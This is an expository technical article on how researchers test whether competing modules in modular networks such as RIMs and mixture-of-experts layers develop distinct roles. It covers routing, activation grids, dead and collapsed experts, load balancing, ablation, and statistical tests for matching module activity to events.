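# Testing whether competing modules in a neural network take on distinct roles

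## Competing modules and the question of what each one does

A modular neural network is made of parts, called modules, that each have their own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A module may be a small network or a block of neurons inside an ordinary layer. In some modular networks, only some of the modules process any given input, and the rest are inactive.

In competitive routing, a rule scores every module on the current input and activates only the k highest scorers, where k is a number the designers fix in advance. This is called top-k selection, and the modules it activates are called the winners. With eight modules and k = 2, six are idle on any one input, though a different six may be idle on the next. This saves computation, since a network can hold many parameters but run only a few of them at a time. Designers also hope that each module will come to handle one kind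 of situation, so that the network copes better when one thing in its surroundings changes and people can understand it one module at a time.

Whether competing modules take on distinct roles has to be tested. Anyone with access to the network can see which modules won, but it is much harder to tell whether a module has a role, meaning a job that people can describe in words and that only that module does. Researchers record when each module wins, compare the record with what was in the input, and switch modules off to see what the network then does worse. Sometimes the record alone is enough to show that specialization has failed, because training has left dead modules that almost never win, or has collapsed into sending nearly every input to one or two modules.

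### One time step of a RIMs network

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) introduced RIMs, the design that most of the early tests examine. A RIMs network is recurrent, meaning that it reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state, a vector of numbers that serves as memory, from each step to the next. It splits this state among N modules, each with its own parameters. At every step, the modules compete to read the input.

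The competition runs on attention, a method of looking things up by similarity. A reader issues a query. Every item on offer has a key and a value, and the reader receives a blend of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q are the queries, the rows of K and V are the keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ is a table of match scores, one for each query-key pair, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the row's total, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to one.

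At the start of each time step, each module computes a query from its own state, using its own weight matrix. The input supplies the keys and values. Goyal and colleagues add a row of zeros to the input, so that a module can attend to this "null" input when the real input holds nothing relevant to it. The k modules that put the least attention weight on the null input win the competition.

In the published equations, a row of zeros produces a key of zeros, so the null input has a match score of 0 for every query. If the real input has a single element and a module's match with it is s, the module's weight on the null input is 1/(1 + eˢ). Suppose five modules have matches of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Their null weights are about 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. With k = 3, the three modules with the lowest null weights win, although the third puts half its attention on the null input. Three modules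 would still win if all five matches were far below zero, because the rule ranks the modules and sets no minimum. A module can therefore win even when the input has little relevance to it.

Each winner then uses its blend of values to update its state through its own recurrent unit (an LSTM or a GRU, two standard types), which has its own parameters. The losers' states stay unchanged. To communicate, each winner then forms a second query from its updated state, and all N modules, including the losers, supply keys and values. The winner adds what it reads to its state, which ends the step.

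Goyal and colleagues let winning modules read from losing ones because an idle module may hold context that becomes relevant later. They also join the modules' representations end to end and feed the result to the part of the network that makes the prediction or picks the action. A losing module can therefore still affect the network's output through something it stored fifty steps earlier, and a chart of winners will not show that influence.

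### The mixture-of-experts layer

The mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, common in large language models, applies top-k selection to modules that have no memory. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) put up to thousands of small feed-forward networks, called experts, into one layer and applied that layer at every position in a text. For an input vector x the output is y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that a router assigns to it. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the k highest scores and applies softmax to them. Every other expert gets a weight of exactly zero, so it contributes nothing to the output and the network need not compute it. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with 64 experts and k = 2, where the network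 can skip 62 experts. An expert carries no state from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next, and the router is a separate component with its own parameters, whereas a RIMs module competes using a query computed from its own memory. The same vector x therefore goes to the same experts each time, apart from the effect of random noise that Shazeer and colleagues add to the scores, while the winners in a RIMs network also depend on earlier inputs.

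### Why competition was expected to divide the work

The expectation comes from research on causality and rests on the claim that physical processes, or mechanisms, mostly run on their own and only occasionally interact. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, two balls follow separate courses, with a negligible pull on each other, until they collide. The descriptions of the mechanisms are independent, meaning that knowing how one works doesn't help in working out another, and changing one leaves the others as they were, even if the quantities they produce are correlated. A network with one module per mechanism would therefore have to relearn only one module when one mechanism changes.

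An ordinary recurrent network is poorly suited to learning this arrangement. Goyal and colleagues point out that to keep N unrelated processes separate in a fully connected state, training would have to set a fraction (N − 1)/N of the connections to exactly zero, which is four fifths of them for five processes. A modular design fixes those connections at zero before training.

The design doesn't determine which module takes which mechanism, but competition between the modules is supposed to. In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo and colleagues (2017) trained a set of experts to undo several unknown transformations that had been applied to the data. The experts competed for each data point, and only the winner, the one that best reversed the transformation, trained on it. Small accidental differences between the experts then grow into a division of labour. For example,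 an expert that starts out slightly better at undoing a shift to the left wins the left-shifted examples, gets better by training on them, and wins still more. The other experts don't train on those examples, so they improve at undoing other transformations.

Goyal and colleagues adopted this argument for RIMs, saying that competition tends to produce independent modules provided that independent mechanisms generated the data. That condition is substantial for an agent that sees rooms and corridors through a camera, because nobody has a list of the mechanisms.

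The argument is also somewhat weaker for RIMs. In the experiment of Parascandolo and colleagues, the winner is chosen after processing the data point, because it handled it best. A RIMs module wins on an attention score before it has processed the input, so the score first has to become a good predictor of how well the module will do. Several RIMs modules also win at once and learn from the same steps, so they may well settle into a shared job that none of them does alone.

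### What separate parameters leave open

Even under the stricter form of competition, the experts did not specialise reliably. Those of Parascandolo and colleagues specialised fully in seven of ten runs, and with random initialisation only one run in ten was arguably good. *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks*, a 2023 follow-up, attributes the problem to a lack of variety, because competition cannot select among experts that all produce equivalent output. It adds a component that forces the experts to differ.

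Modules with separate parameters do not necessarily take on distinct roles. Two modules with different weights can compute the same function, and one job can be spread over several modules. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) make this point about mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They then propose Sparse Competitive Modules, a method in which blocks of neurons in an ordinary layer compete for each input.

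Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether structural separation leads modules to specialise, in a setting highly favourable to specialisation. They built networks of two recurrent modules with 25 neurons each and showed each module its own handwritten digit. To solve the task, a module had to recognise its own digit and learn roughly one bit about the other digit, whether it was odd or even. They varied the number of connections between the modules and measured structural separation with a standard index, Q, which has a maximum of 0.5 for two such modules. Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, which in their formula means that fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections between the modules exists. It rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. These are toy networks, and their modules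 do not compete to read the input, so the finding is evidence against structural separation as a source of distinct roles but does not test the effect of competition.

The working-memory experiment in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* supports the same conclusion. The task had two independent memory channels and the network had two groups of neurons, so each group could have handled one channel. But when training did not penalise information shared between the groups, the networks developed mixed selectivity, and their responses did not separate by channel.

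Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, come closer to the case of interest, because their modules have learned activation weights. On artificial data with known rules, ordinary training did not find the one-module-per-rule solution, although the architecture could represent it. They also point out that a modular network may outperform a single large one simply because it is easier to optimise, although people often credit specialisation.

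The training loss measures error on the task. If a tidy division of labour between modules and a tangled one reach the same error, the loss does not favour the tidy one unless someone adds a term that does.

### Used selectively, needed, or distinct

People who call modules "specialised" tend to conflate three claims: that the network uses a module selectively, that the module matters, and that it has a role of its own. These claims need different evidence, and some can be true when others are false.

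A module's usage is the share of inputs or time steps on which it wins. The network uses a module selectively if the module wins more often on some kinds of input than its overall share would predict. Comparing a log of winners with a description of the inputs is enough to check this, but not enough to show that winning had any effect. For example, an agent that walks through rooms might have a module that wins whenever a door is in view. If the rest of the network has learned to ignore that module's output, the module is still used selectively but contributes nothing to the agent's behavior.

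To show that a module matters, someone has to intervene by switching it off and seeing whether behaviour changes. This test can still fail to show what the module does. A module that stores the agent's instructions might be vital at every step without favouring any kind of input. Modules may also be co-adapted, so that one works properly only when particular others are present. Removing one of them then disrupts everything, and the size of the disruption doesn't indicate what role the module had.

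A role requires more than either. People must be able to state the job, the module must do it, and the other modules must not. The last condition is the easiest to forget. If two modules can both handle doors, neither has a role of its own, even though each may win selectively at doors. Switching off either one may have little effect because the other covers for it. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) includes this exclusivity in its definition of functional specialisation: a system is specialised to the extent that a particular function consistently recruits only a part of it.

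Neuroscientists have long drawn the same distinctions. Béna and Goodman start from properties that the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed for mental modules, including that a module responds only to specific types of input, carries out a sub-function of some larger function, and keeps working when another module is damaged. Recordings of brain activity give evidence about the first of these properties, and lesions about the last. Béna and Goodman warn that activity and lesions together might still not fully explain function, but in an artificial network a researcher can at least apply both precisely to the same system.

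### Two meanings of "ablation"

The word for switching something off causes trouble of its own, because machine-learning papers use "ablation" for two quite different experiments.

More commonly, researchers remove a feature of the design and train a new network without it. Goyal and colleagues did this with the communication step of RIMs, using a copying task in which the network receives ten digits and must reproduce them after a long blank. With six modules and four winners, the error after a blank of 200 steps was 0.00 for the full design and 5.0 for the networks trained without communication. This shows that communication helps on this task, but it doesn't show what any one of the six modules does.

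Module ablation switches off one or more modules in a trained network and measures the change in behaviour. Because training has finished, the rest of the network can't reorganise to compensate. Béna and Goodman freeze the trained network, train a single readout to identify the digits from the states of both modules, and then mask one module to measure how far the readout's performance falls. Only this kind of experiment can provide evidence about modules' roles. It also matters how a module is switched off. Forcing a RIMs module to lose the competition freezes its state, but the winning modules can still read that state unless it is set to zero.

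### The Meta-RIMs agent

Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021) report both kinds of ablation under one heading in *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*. In one experiment they swap which parameters learn quickly and which learn slowly, and train again. In another they turn off some of a trained agent's winning modules. That agent, Meta-RIMs, is a convenient test case because it is small enough that a person can watch every module at every step.

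The agent has five modules, three of which are usually active. It acts in MiniGrid and BabyAI, two related collections of simple grid worlds with walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes. At each step it receives an image of the part of the grid in front of it and a line of text stating its mission. An encoder processes the image, the text becomes a vector, and both go to the modules, which compete and communicate as in any RIMs network. In the DoorKey environment, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. In MemoryS13Random, it sees an object at the start, walks down a hallway that ends in a split, and must choose the side with the matching object. The agent receives a reward only if it succeeds within a step limit. The reward for success after n of n_max permitted steps is 1 − 0.9n/n_max, so an agent that uses half the permitted steps gets 0.55.

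Madan and colleagues changed the training, which runs in two loops. Both use proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. The fast loop works on short stretches of experience. It updates the parameters of the winning modules and the policy head, the output that picks actions, while the attention parameters stay fixed. The slow loop works on stretches four times as long. It updates the value head, which predicts future reward, and the attention parameters for both reading the input and communication between modules, while the modules themselves stay fixed. The researchers reasoned that the modules hold knowledge that may need quick revision when the task changes, while the pattern of what each module reads should be more stable.

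This might help roles to form, because the attention parameters stay fixed while the fast loop runs, so a module is more likely to keep getting the same sort of input for long enough to become good at it. But all five modules train towards a single objective, success at the mission, which doesn't assign doors to one module and hallways to another. If roles do form, a different module, or several together, could take on the same role in a second agent trained from a different random start.

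## Recording which modules are active and finding dead ones

Researchers need to know when a module runs before they can say what it does. This is easy to record by adding code that, at each time step of a sequence, writes a 1 for every module that wins the step and a 0 for every module that loses. With N modules and T steps, the trained network's record is a table of N rows and T columns. Researchers draw it as an activation grid, with time running from left to right and a filled cell for every 1. In a mixture-of-experts model, the columns are tokens, and each layer needs its own grid because it has its own experts and router.

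Every column of the grid has exactly k filled cells because the routing rule always picks k modules. The fraction of a row that is filled is that module's usage. A module with an empty row is dead, and one with a solid row is always active. If a row is broken into blocks, the module switches on and off with some other variable, but the grid alone doesn't show which one.

### The grids for DynamicObstacles and PutNear

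Madan and colleagues drew such grids for a trained Meta-RIMs agent in two environments, with each grid covering a fixed-length stretch of the agent's experience. In DynamicObstacles, the agent has to reach a goal in the corner of a room while obstacles move around it, and it loses a lot of reward if it hits one. In PutNear, the agent has to put one specified object beside another, in a room where much less is moving. Module activity was more varied in DynamicObstacles, while in PutNear some modules won far more consistently than others. Every module won at some point in both environments, so Madan and colleagues report no dead modules.

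The paper compares this to people, who need a wider set of skills in a busy scene than in a quiet one. That may be right, but the input alone could also explain the pattern. The modules compete on how well their queries match the input, so an input that changes a lot from step to step will change their ranking more often, whether or not they have learned different things. The two grids also may not be strictly comparable. The caption lists one setting with three winners out of five and another with two, without matching either to an environment, while the appendix lists three winners for every environment. Three winners fill 60% of the cells and two fill 40%, which by itself changes how busy a grid looks.

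The absence of dead modules is weak evidence that the modules have distinct roles. With three winners out of five at each step, at most two modules could be dead. If the agent picked its winners at random, the chance that a particular module would miss ten steps in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so random selection would almost certainly leave no empty rows either. The grids do rule out collapse, which is somewhat informative because the published training objective rewards good actions, accurate predictions of reward and some variety in the actions, but has no term for spreading the work over the modules.

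### The effective number of modules

Anyone can read five rows by eye, but a layer in a current language model may have hundreds of experts, so researchers boil the grid down to a number. Let pᵢ be module i's share of all selections. The entropy of the shares is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one module takes everything and ln N when all N modules share equally. Rossigneux and Haroun check for collapse with exp(H), which they call the effective number of used modules. If m modules share the selections equally and the rest get none, exp(H) is exactly m.

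Suppose five modules have shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and 0. The first two contribute 0.347 nats each to the entropy, the next two 0.260 each, and the last nothing. The total is 1.213 nats, and exp(1.213) is about 3.4. Four modules are alive, but usage is as concentrated as if about 3.4 modules shared the work equally. We can't tell from this number whether any module is dead, because shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 also give about 3.4 with all five modules in use.

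When k is above 1, the usages have to be divided by k before they go into the entropy formula. They add up to k, because every step has k winners, and the formula needs shares that add up to 1. Suppose the same three of five modules win at every step, so the usages are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Without rescaling, the formula gives an entropy of 0 and an effective number of 1, although three modules are working. Dividing by k gives each of the three a share of one third, and the effective number is correctly 3. But no share can now exceed 1/k, so the effective number can't fall below k and is hard to interpret without knowing k. A value of 3 is total collapse in an agent with three winners per step, but in a network with one winner it would mean that the work is spread fairly widely.

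The effective number of experts can also settle apparent disagreements about real models. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, logged the routers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba with 256 experts per layer and k = 8. The entropy of expert use was 0.889 of its maximum on Wikipedia text and 0.915 on code, and they call the load well balanced. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) instead describes expert use in trained models as highly uneven. Both descriptions fit Chen and Yao's numbers. The entropies are close to the maximum, but 0.889 of the maximum corresponds to an effective number of 256^0.889, or about 138 experts, as if the layer used 138 experts equally and never used the other 118. The effective number for code is about 160.

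### How collapse feeds itself

Collapse was a known problem well before language models used experts. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) describes how it happens. The router gives larger weights to the experts that happen to do best on the first few examples. Those experts then get more training, which improves them and raises their weights further. Shazeer and colleagues found that the router in their much larger layers also tended to pick the same few experts every time.

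The same loop can occur in networks without experts. In Rossigneux and Haroun's networks, the classification loss trains only the winning block of neurons, so a block that responds slightly more strongly than the others wins more examples, gets more gradient and increases its advantage. If one of K equal blocks wins every input, the layer uses only 1/K of its capacity.

This is almost the same loop that was supposed to produce a division of labour, but there each expert had an early advantage on one kind of input, such as left-shifted images. Collapse happens when one module is slightly better on every kind of input early on, so the others never get enough training to specialise.

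A load-balancing loss is the usual remedy. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, add this term to the training loss:

L = α Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ, with fᵢ = (N / kT) × (number of tokens that go to expert i)

Here T is the number of tokens, N is the number of experts the router can choose from, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to expert i, and α sets the strength of the term. If the experts are used evenly, each gets a fraction k/N of the tokens, so the factor N/k makes every fᵢ equal to 1. The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is also 1. Suppose instead that the router picks one of four experts for each token and always picks expert 1, giving it an average probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. Then f₁ is 4, the other fᵢ are 0, and the sum is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8.

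The counts aren't differentiable, because an expert either gets a token or doesn't. Training therefore acts on the probabilities, and pushes down hardest on the probabilities of the experts with the highest counts. Expert 1's probability falls until other experts start to get tokens, and those experts then get gradient from the task too.

The same loss also evens out the load across machines, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from preventing collapse. Large models spread their experts over many machines, and an overloaded machine delays the others. An even load makes the best use of the hardware but may make the model worse. Dai and colleagues therefore keep α small for individual experts and penalize imbalance between whole devices more strongly.

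### Why enforced balance is weak evidence about roles

If training penalises uneven use of modules, even use is mainly evidence that the penalty worked. A router that assigned tokens by an arbitrary rule would incur as low a penalty as one that divided the work sensibly.

*Expert Race* (2025) gives a toy example in which four experts each process two tokens, so the load is perfectly balanced. But experts 1 and 2 get the same tokens as each other, and so do experts 3 and 4. The layer has an effective number of 4 but behaves like a layer with two wider experts. The loss can't detect this because it measures only how much each expert gets, not whether two experts get the same tokens. Rossigneux and Haroun's clustered baseline is a trained example. It had an effective number of 3.83 out of 4, although its favoured module carried almost no information about the class of the image.

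Balancing can even hinder experts from taking on distinct roles, and how much it does so depends on the set of tokens over which the loss balances their use. If that set is one short document of computer code, the loss pushes the router to spread code over all the experts, so none can specialise in it. With a large mixed batch, some experts can take most of the code as long as others take most of the prose. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found that balancing over the whole batch left more room for experts to specialise by domain, while models balanced in the usual way, over small pieces of a batch, hardly did so. In the small-scale experiments of *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), balancing within single sequences forced a nearly direct trade-off between specialisation and even use, and balancing over a wider set of tokens eased it.

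The strength of the balancing loss also matters. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) measured how much information the choice of expert carries about the text's domain. Raising the loss weight α from 0.01 to 0.08 and then to 0.4 made the load more even and removed more of that information at each step. A flatter usage chart can therefore indicate less specialisation. The Meta-RIMs grids are slightly better evidence in this respect because no balancing term produced their full rows, but full rows are still weak evidence of distinct roles.

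### What an empty row means

An empty row means that the module never won on the inputs tested. If a module wins on a fraction u of tokens and tokens are independent, the chance of never seeing it win in T tokens is (1 − u)ᵀ. For an expert that wins once in 10,000 tokens, that chance is about 90% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 100,000. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the necessary sample is larger. It also has to include the right kinds of text, because an expert for Hungarian will look dead on any amount of English.

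Chen and Yao used 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia text and code, enough for an average expert to win more than 15,000 times per domain. They found almost no dead experts. The median number of experts per layer that never won was 0, and the maximum was 1 of 256. In the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the median was 1 of 512. *PRIME* (2026) reports that 24.5% of experts in an older model from the same family, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had "near-zero usage" on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The two studies used different models and different criteria. *PRIME* does not state how low usage has to be to count as near zero, and a quarter of the experts could easily fall under a generous threshold without any being dead.

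These counts depend heavily on the choice of text. Chen and Yao found that the half of each layer's experts used most on code carried 81.3% of the routing weight on code, while the half used most on Wikipedia text carried only 38.0% of it. Many experts that are little used on one of these kinds of text are used heavily on the other.

Whether a module is dead can also change during training and with k. *GatePro* (2025), which proposes a method for selecting more diverse experts, counts the experts that receive no tokens at each training step. In one layer of the baseline models, this count took about 3,000 steps to fall from 128 to 20, and deeper layers generally took longer than shallow ones to use all their experts. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that 30–32% of experts were dead under earlier balancing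 set-ups. Raising k from 2 to 4 during training reduced this to 0 of 1,024. However, when the same trained model ran with k = 1, some experts became inactive again because they had only ever been selected as second choice or lower.

### Rare, silent and always-on modules

A nearly empty row is easy to mistake for a dead one. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) logged DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a Chinese open-weight model, on a set of mathematics problems and found a long tail of experts with activation rates below 2%, some of them close to zero. Removing the least active quarter still cut accuracy on mathematical reasoning by more than 10%. (The model has 64 routed experts and k = 6, so under even use each would win on 9.4% of tokens but take 1.6% of selections. Whether 2% is low depends on which of these the figure refers to.)

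The opposite mistake is to count a module as active because it wins. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that winning only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and that its output may still be close to zero. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector for the token, and later layers read that vector. Expert i adds gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), its output scaled by the router's weight. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure activity by the length of what the expert adds:

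gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 0.1 scores 0.06. Another with a weight of only 0.2 and an output of length 5 scores 1.0, so the expert that the router ranked lower changes the vector far more. A score near zero is fairly good evidence that an expert did nothing. A high score is weaker evidence that it did something useful, because two experts' outputs can cancel, or point in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

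The way this measure is averaged determines whether rare experts look important. Suppose expert A wins on one token in a thousand and scores 5 when it does, while expert B wins on every second token and scores 0.01. Averaged over all tokens, both score 0.005. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) averages only over the tokens on which an expert wins, which gives 5 for A and 0.01 for B. The paper used this average to choose which experts to remove from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a programming model that originally scored 0.841 on a coding benchmark. Removing the half of the experts with the lowest averages reduced the score to 0.822, while removing the least-used half reduced it to 0.007.

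Removing the least-used experts does not always do so much damage. In the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing the least-used quarter lowered the coding score only from 0.814 to 0.805, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.721 to 0.600. Lasby and colleagues had counted usage on programming data. Counting it on general web text helped the multiple-choice scores only slightly, so the choice of data is probably not the whole explanation. Some of these experts seem to be needed even though they are rarely used.

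Other modules are nearly always active. Designers sometimes build these in, as Dai and colleagues do with shared experts that process every token, but they can also emerge among competing experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for experts that rank among the top k in more than 80% of nine subject areas, from mathematics to law. In the layers it lists for three models, two to five such experts received between 29.7% and 70.5% of the routing weight. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each multiple-choice question. Such prompts tend to end similarly whatever the subject, so the format may explain part of the agreement between subjects. Chen and Yao, who logged every token, found much less overlap between text and code, though in different models.

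A module with a solid row wins on every input, so its wins can't correspond to any particular kind of input, and we can't learn anything more about it from the grid.

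## Matching activity to parts of the input or state space

To find out what a module's activity follows, researchers look for an event, such as the agent picking up a key, or for a region of the state space, which is the set of all situations the agent can be in. Testing a match takes two rates:

a = share of steps inside the event on which the module wins

b = share of steps outside the event on which the module wins

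A module is associated with an event if it wins a clearly higher share of the steps where the event occurs than of the other steps. Suppose an agent spends 50 of 1,000 steps beside a door, and a module wins on 45 of those and on 285 of the other 950. It wins 90% of the steps beside doors and 30% of the rest, so it is associated with doors. If it had won on 855 of the other 950 steps, both shares would be 90%, and its activity would be unrelated to doors. Checking only the steps beside doors wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the module wins 90% of those steps in both.

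### Two modules in MemoryS13Random

Madan and colleagues looked for such matches in MemoryS13Random, the task in which the agent must go to the matching object at the junction at the end of a hallway. They plotted the activity of a trained agent's five modules over 20 episodes (attempts at the task) and compared the plots by eye with the agent's behaviour near the end of each episode. Module 5 was always active when the agent was about to reach the goal, and module 2 was active near the junction. They concluded that the modules take on specific roles.

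For module 5, this gives a (100%) but not b. Three of the five modules win at every step, so the average usage is 60%. If module 5 won at random on 60% of steps, the chance that it would win at one chosen step in all 20 episodes would be 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004, so the result would be strong evidence of a link with the goal. But module 5's own usage could be higher than the average. If it were 95%, the chance would be 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and 20 hits out of 20 would be weak evidence. The other four modules would then have an average usage of about 51%, which is possible, and some modules in the PutNear grid won far more consistently than others. The chance stays below 5% only if module 5's usage is below about 86%. A report of this kind of match therefore has to include the module's usage, or preferably b.

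The definition of the event matters as much as the usage. In the main text, module 2 is active when the agent is about to reach the junction. In the appendix, it is active around the second-to-last step and when the agent is at the split. These could be different roles, one tied to a place and the other to the time left in the episode. A loose definition also makes chance hits more likely. If a win on any of three steps counts as a hit, a module that wins at random on 60% of steps has a 1 − 0.4³ = 94% chance of a hit in each episode. Its chance of a hit in all 20 episodes is about 0.27, compared with 0.00004 for a single fixed step.

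The 20 episodes may also provide less evidence than 20 separate observations, because the agent does much the same thing at the end of each one. When the input and the modules' states are similar, the routing rule will pick mostly the same winners. Three of the five modules have to win at every step, so in any situation that repeats closely, three will be "always active" whatever they have learned. A module stands out only if it wins less often in other situations.

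Even if module 5 favours the goal, being near the goal can't explain most of its activity unless its usage is low. In an episode of 15 steps, a module with 60% usage wins nine times. If the approach to the goal takes the last two steps, at least seven of those wins happen elsewhere, and "active near the goal" doesn't describe them.

### Shuffling the record

The calculations with 0.6 and 0.95 treat each observation as independent, which is wrong for successive steps of one episode. Consecutive inputs are similar and a module's state carries over, so a module that wins at one step will probably win at the next. If the 50 steps beside a door came from five visits of ten steps each, they are closer to five independent observations than to 50.

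A shuffling test can allow for this. The researcher keeps the record of events fixed and shifts the module's row by a random number of steps within each episode, moving whatever falls off the end to the beginning. This keeps the module's usage and nearly all of its runs of consecutive wins, but breaks any link with the events. The researcher then recalculates a − b and repeats the procedure thousands of times. If only 10 of 10,000 shuffled records give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling single steps instead would break up the runs and make chance matches look rarer than they are.

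Sliding doesn't rule out every alternative explanation. A module that switches on late in every episode would pass the test for "about to reach the goal", because the goal always comes last. To check for this, the researcher can pair the activity from one episode with the events of another, lining both up from the first step. If episodes differ in length, a module that follows the step count will match the wrong episode about as well as its own, while a module that responds to the goal will match its own much better. If all episodes have the same length, both kinds of module will match the wrong episode as well as their own, so this shuffle can't distinguish them.

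Testing many modules against many events also produces matches by luck. Take a module with 85% usage and ten possible events, each of which happens once per episode. The chance of a perfect record over 20 episodes is about 4% for any one event, but about 33% for at least one of the ten, if the events are independent. A simple correction is to multiply the chance for a single pair by the number of pairs. Five modules and ten events make 50 pairs, so 0.00004 becomes 0.002, and module 5's record would still be hard to explain by luck if its usage really were 60%. A shuffling test can do this more precisely. For each shuffled record, the researcher calculates a − b for all 50 pairs and keeps only the largest value, then compares the largest real difference with these values. The researcher has to slide all the modules' rows together, because the routing rule makes each module's activity depend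 on the others'.

No shuffle fully corrects for choosing the event after looking at the plot. A person who notices that module 5 is on near the goal might equally have noticed a module that was on at the first turn, or off whenever a wall was close, and there is no way to count all the patterns they might have noticed. The remedy is to write down the module, the event and the exact steps that count before running fresh episodes. For a module with 60% usage, ten fresh episodes without a miss would be enough, since the probability of that happening by chance is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. With 95% usage, it would take 59 episodes without a miss to bring that probability below 5%. Madan and colleagues describe a pattern found by inspecting 20 episodes and report no second set, so their result is best read as a hypothesis about modules 5 and 2.

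### Events that occur together

A module may also pass all these tests and still respond to something other than the named event. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), which studies when the units of a network come to represent separate things, gives an example. An agent moves around a small grid and must track its position relative to three objects. If the placements of the objects are correlated, neurons that encode only the third object also carry information about the first and second. Someone who compared these neurons' activity with the positions of all three objects would wrongly conclude that they encode a mixture.

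Shuffling doesn't help here, because the statistical link between the neurons and the other two objects is real. The researcher has to find or create cases in which the candidates don't occur together, for example by placing the objects independently. In MemoryS13Random, the junction and the goal always come close together and near the end of the episode, so a module that responds to the junction may still be active at the goal a step or two later. Adding an extra junction early in the hallway, or a long walk between the junction and the goal, would show which of the two module 2 responds to.

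### Marking events by program or by hand

Carvalho, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Attending Recurrent Modules for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a program to mark events instead of picking them out of a plot. Their agent, FARM, has recurrent modules that all update at every step, so no module wins a competition to update. They measured a module's activity by the length of its state vector. The agent walks down a hallway full of objects to fetch a key that matches a box. The program cut 2,000 episodes, set in hallways longer than any in training, into six kinds of event: picking up or dropping a ball, a wrong key or the correct key. They used activity over whole episodes as the baseline.

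Some modules favoured particular events. Module 4 was selective for dropping a wrong key, and module 6 for picking up the correct one. Carvalho and colleagues then repeated the analysis on a network with random weights, and each module's activity was the same for all six events. This control is worth running on any modular network because even an untrained routing rule may select different modules for inputs that look different. Selectivity is evidence of a learned role only if it exceeds that of an untrained copy.

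A fixed list of events can leave out relevant behaviour. Module 0 became noticeably active when the agent walked around an obstacle, but the program had no category for that, so the researchers could report it only as an informal observation. They also found that the activity of modules 2 and 6 rose and fell together when the agent picked up the correct key, and moved in opposite directions when it dropped a wrong object. They concluded that subsets of modules represent events jointly, and contrasted this with the specialisation reported for RIMs. Testing one module at a time can miss joint representation. An agent in which three of five modules win has only ten possible sets of winners, so a researcher can also compare how often each set occurs inside and outside an event.

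A more recent agent shows a much stronger match. In *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four experts to do household tasks in a text-based simulation. The router picks one expert for each action, not for each token. Over 500 test episodes, one expert handled 81.7% of the actions that manipulated objects, and other experts handled 73.2% of exploration, 64.1% of navigation and 71.3% of recovery from mistakes.

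Yang and colleagues compare these figures with the 25% expected if actions went to the four experts at random. A better baseline is each expert's share of all steps, which need not be 25%. An estimate elsewhere in the paper implies that the manipulation expert handles about 35% of steps, and 81.7% is still more than twice that. The steps are far from independent, because training penalises every change of expert and the router keeps the same expert for 4.8 steps on average. But with 8.4 changes per episode, the 500 episodes contain roughly 4,700 stretches under a single expert, which is more than enough to detect differences of this size.

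Circular labelling is a subtler risk. The paper formally defines a phase as a stretch during which the router keeps the same expert, so if the labels came from that definition, experts would match phases automatically. The human labels are therefore the more valuable evidence. Three people marked the phases in 50 episodes, and the router's phases matched theirs on 87% of steps, with most disagreements at unclear boundaries. That figure isn't corrected for chance. If exploration took up 60% of the steps, a router that always chose the exploration expert would match the human labels on 60% of steps.

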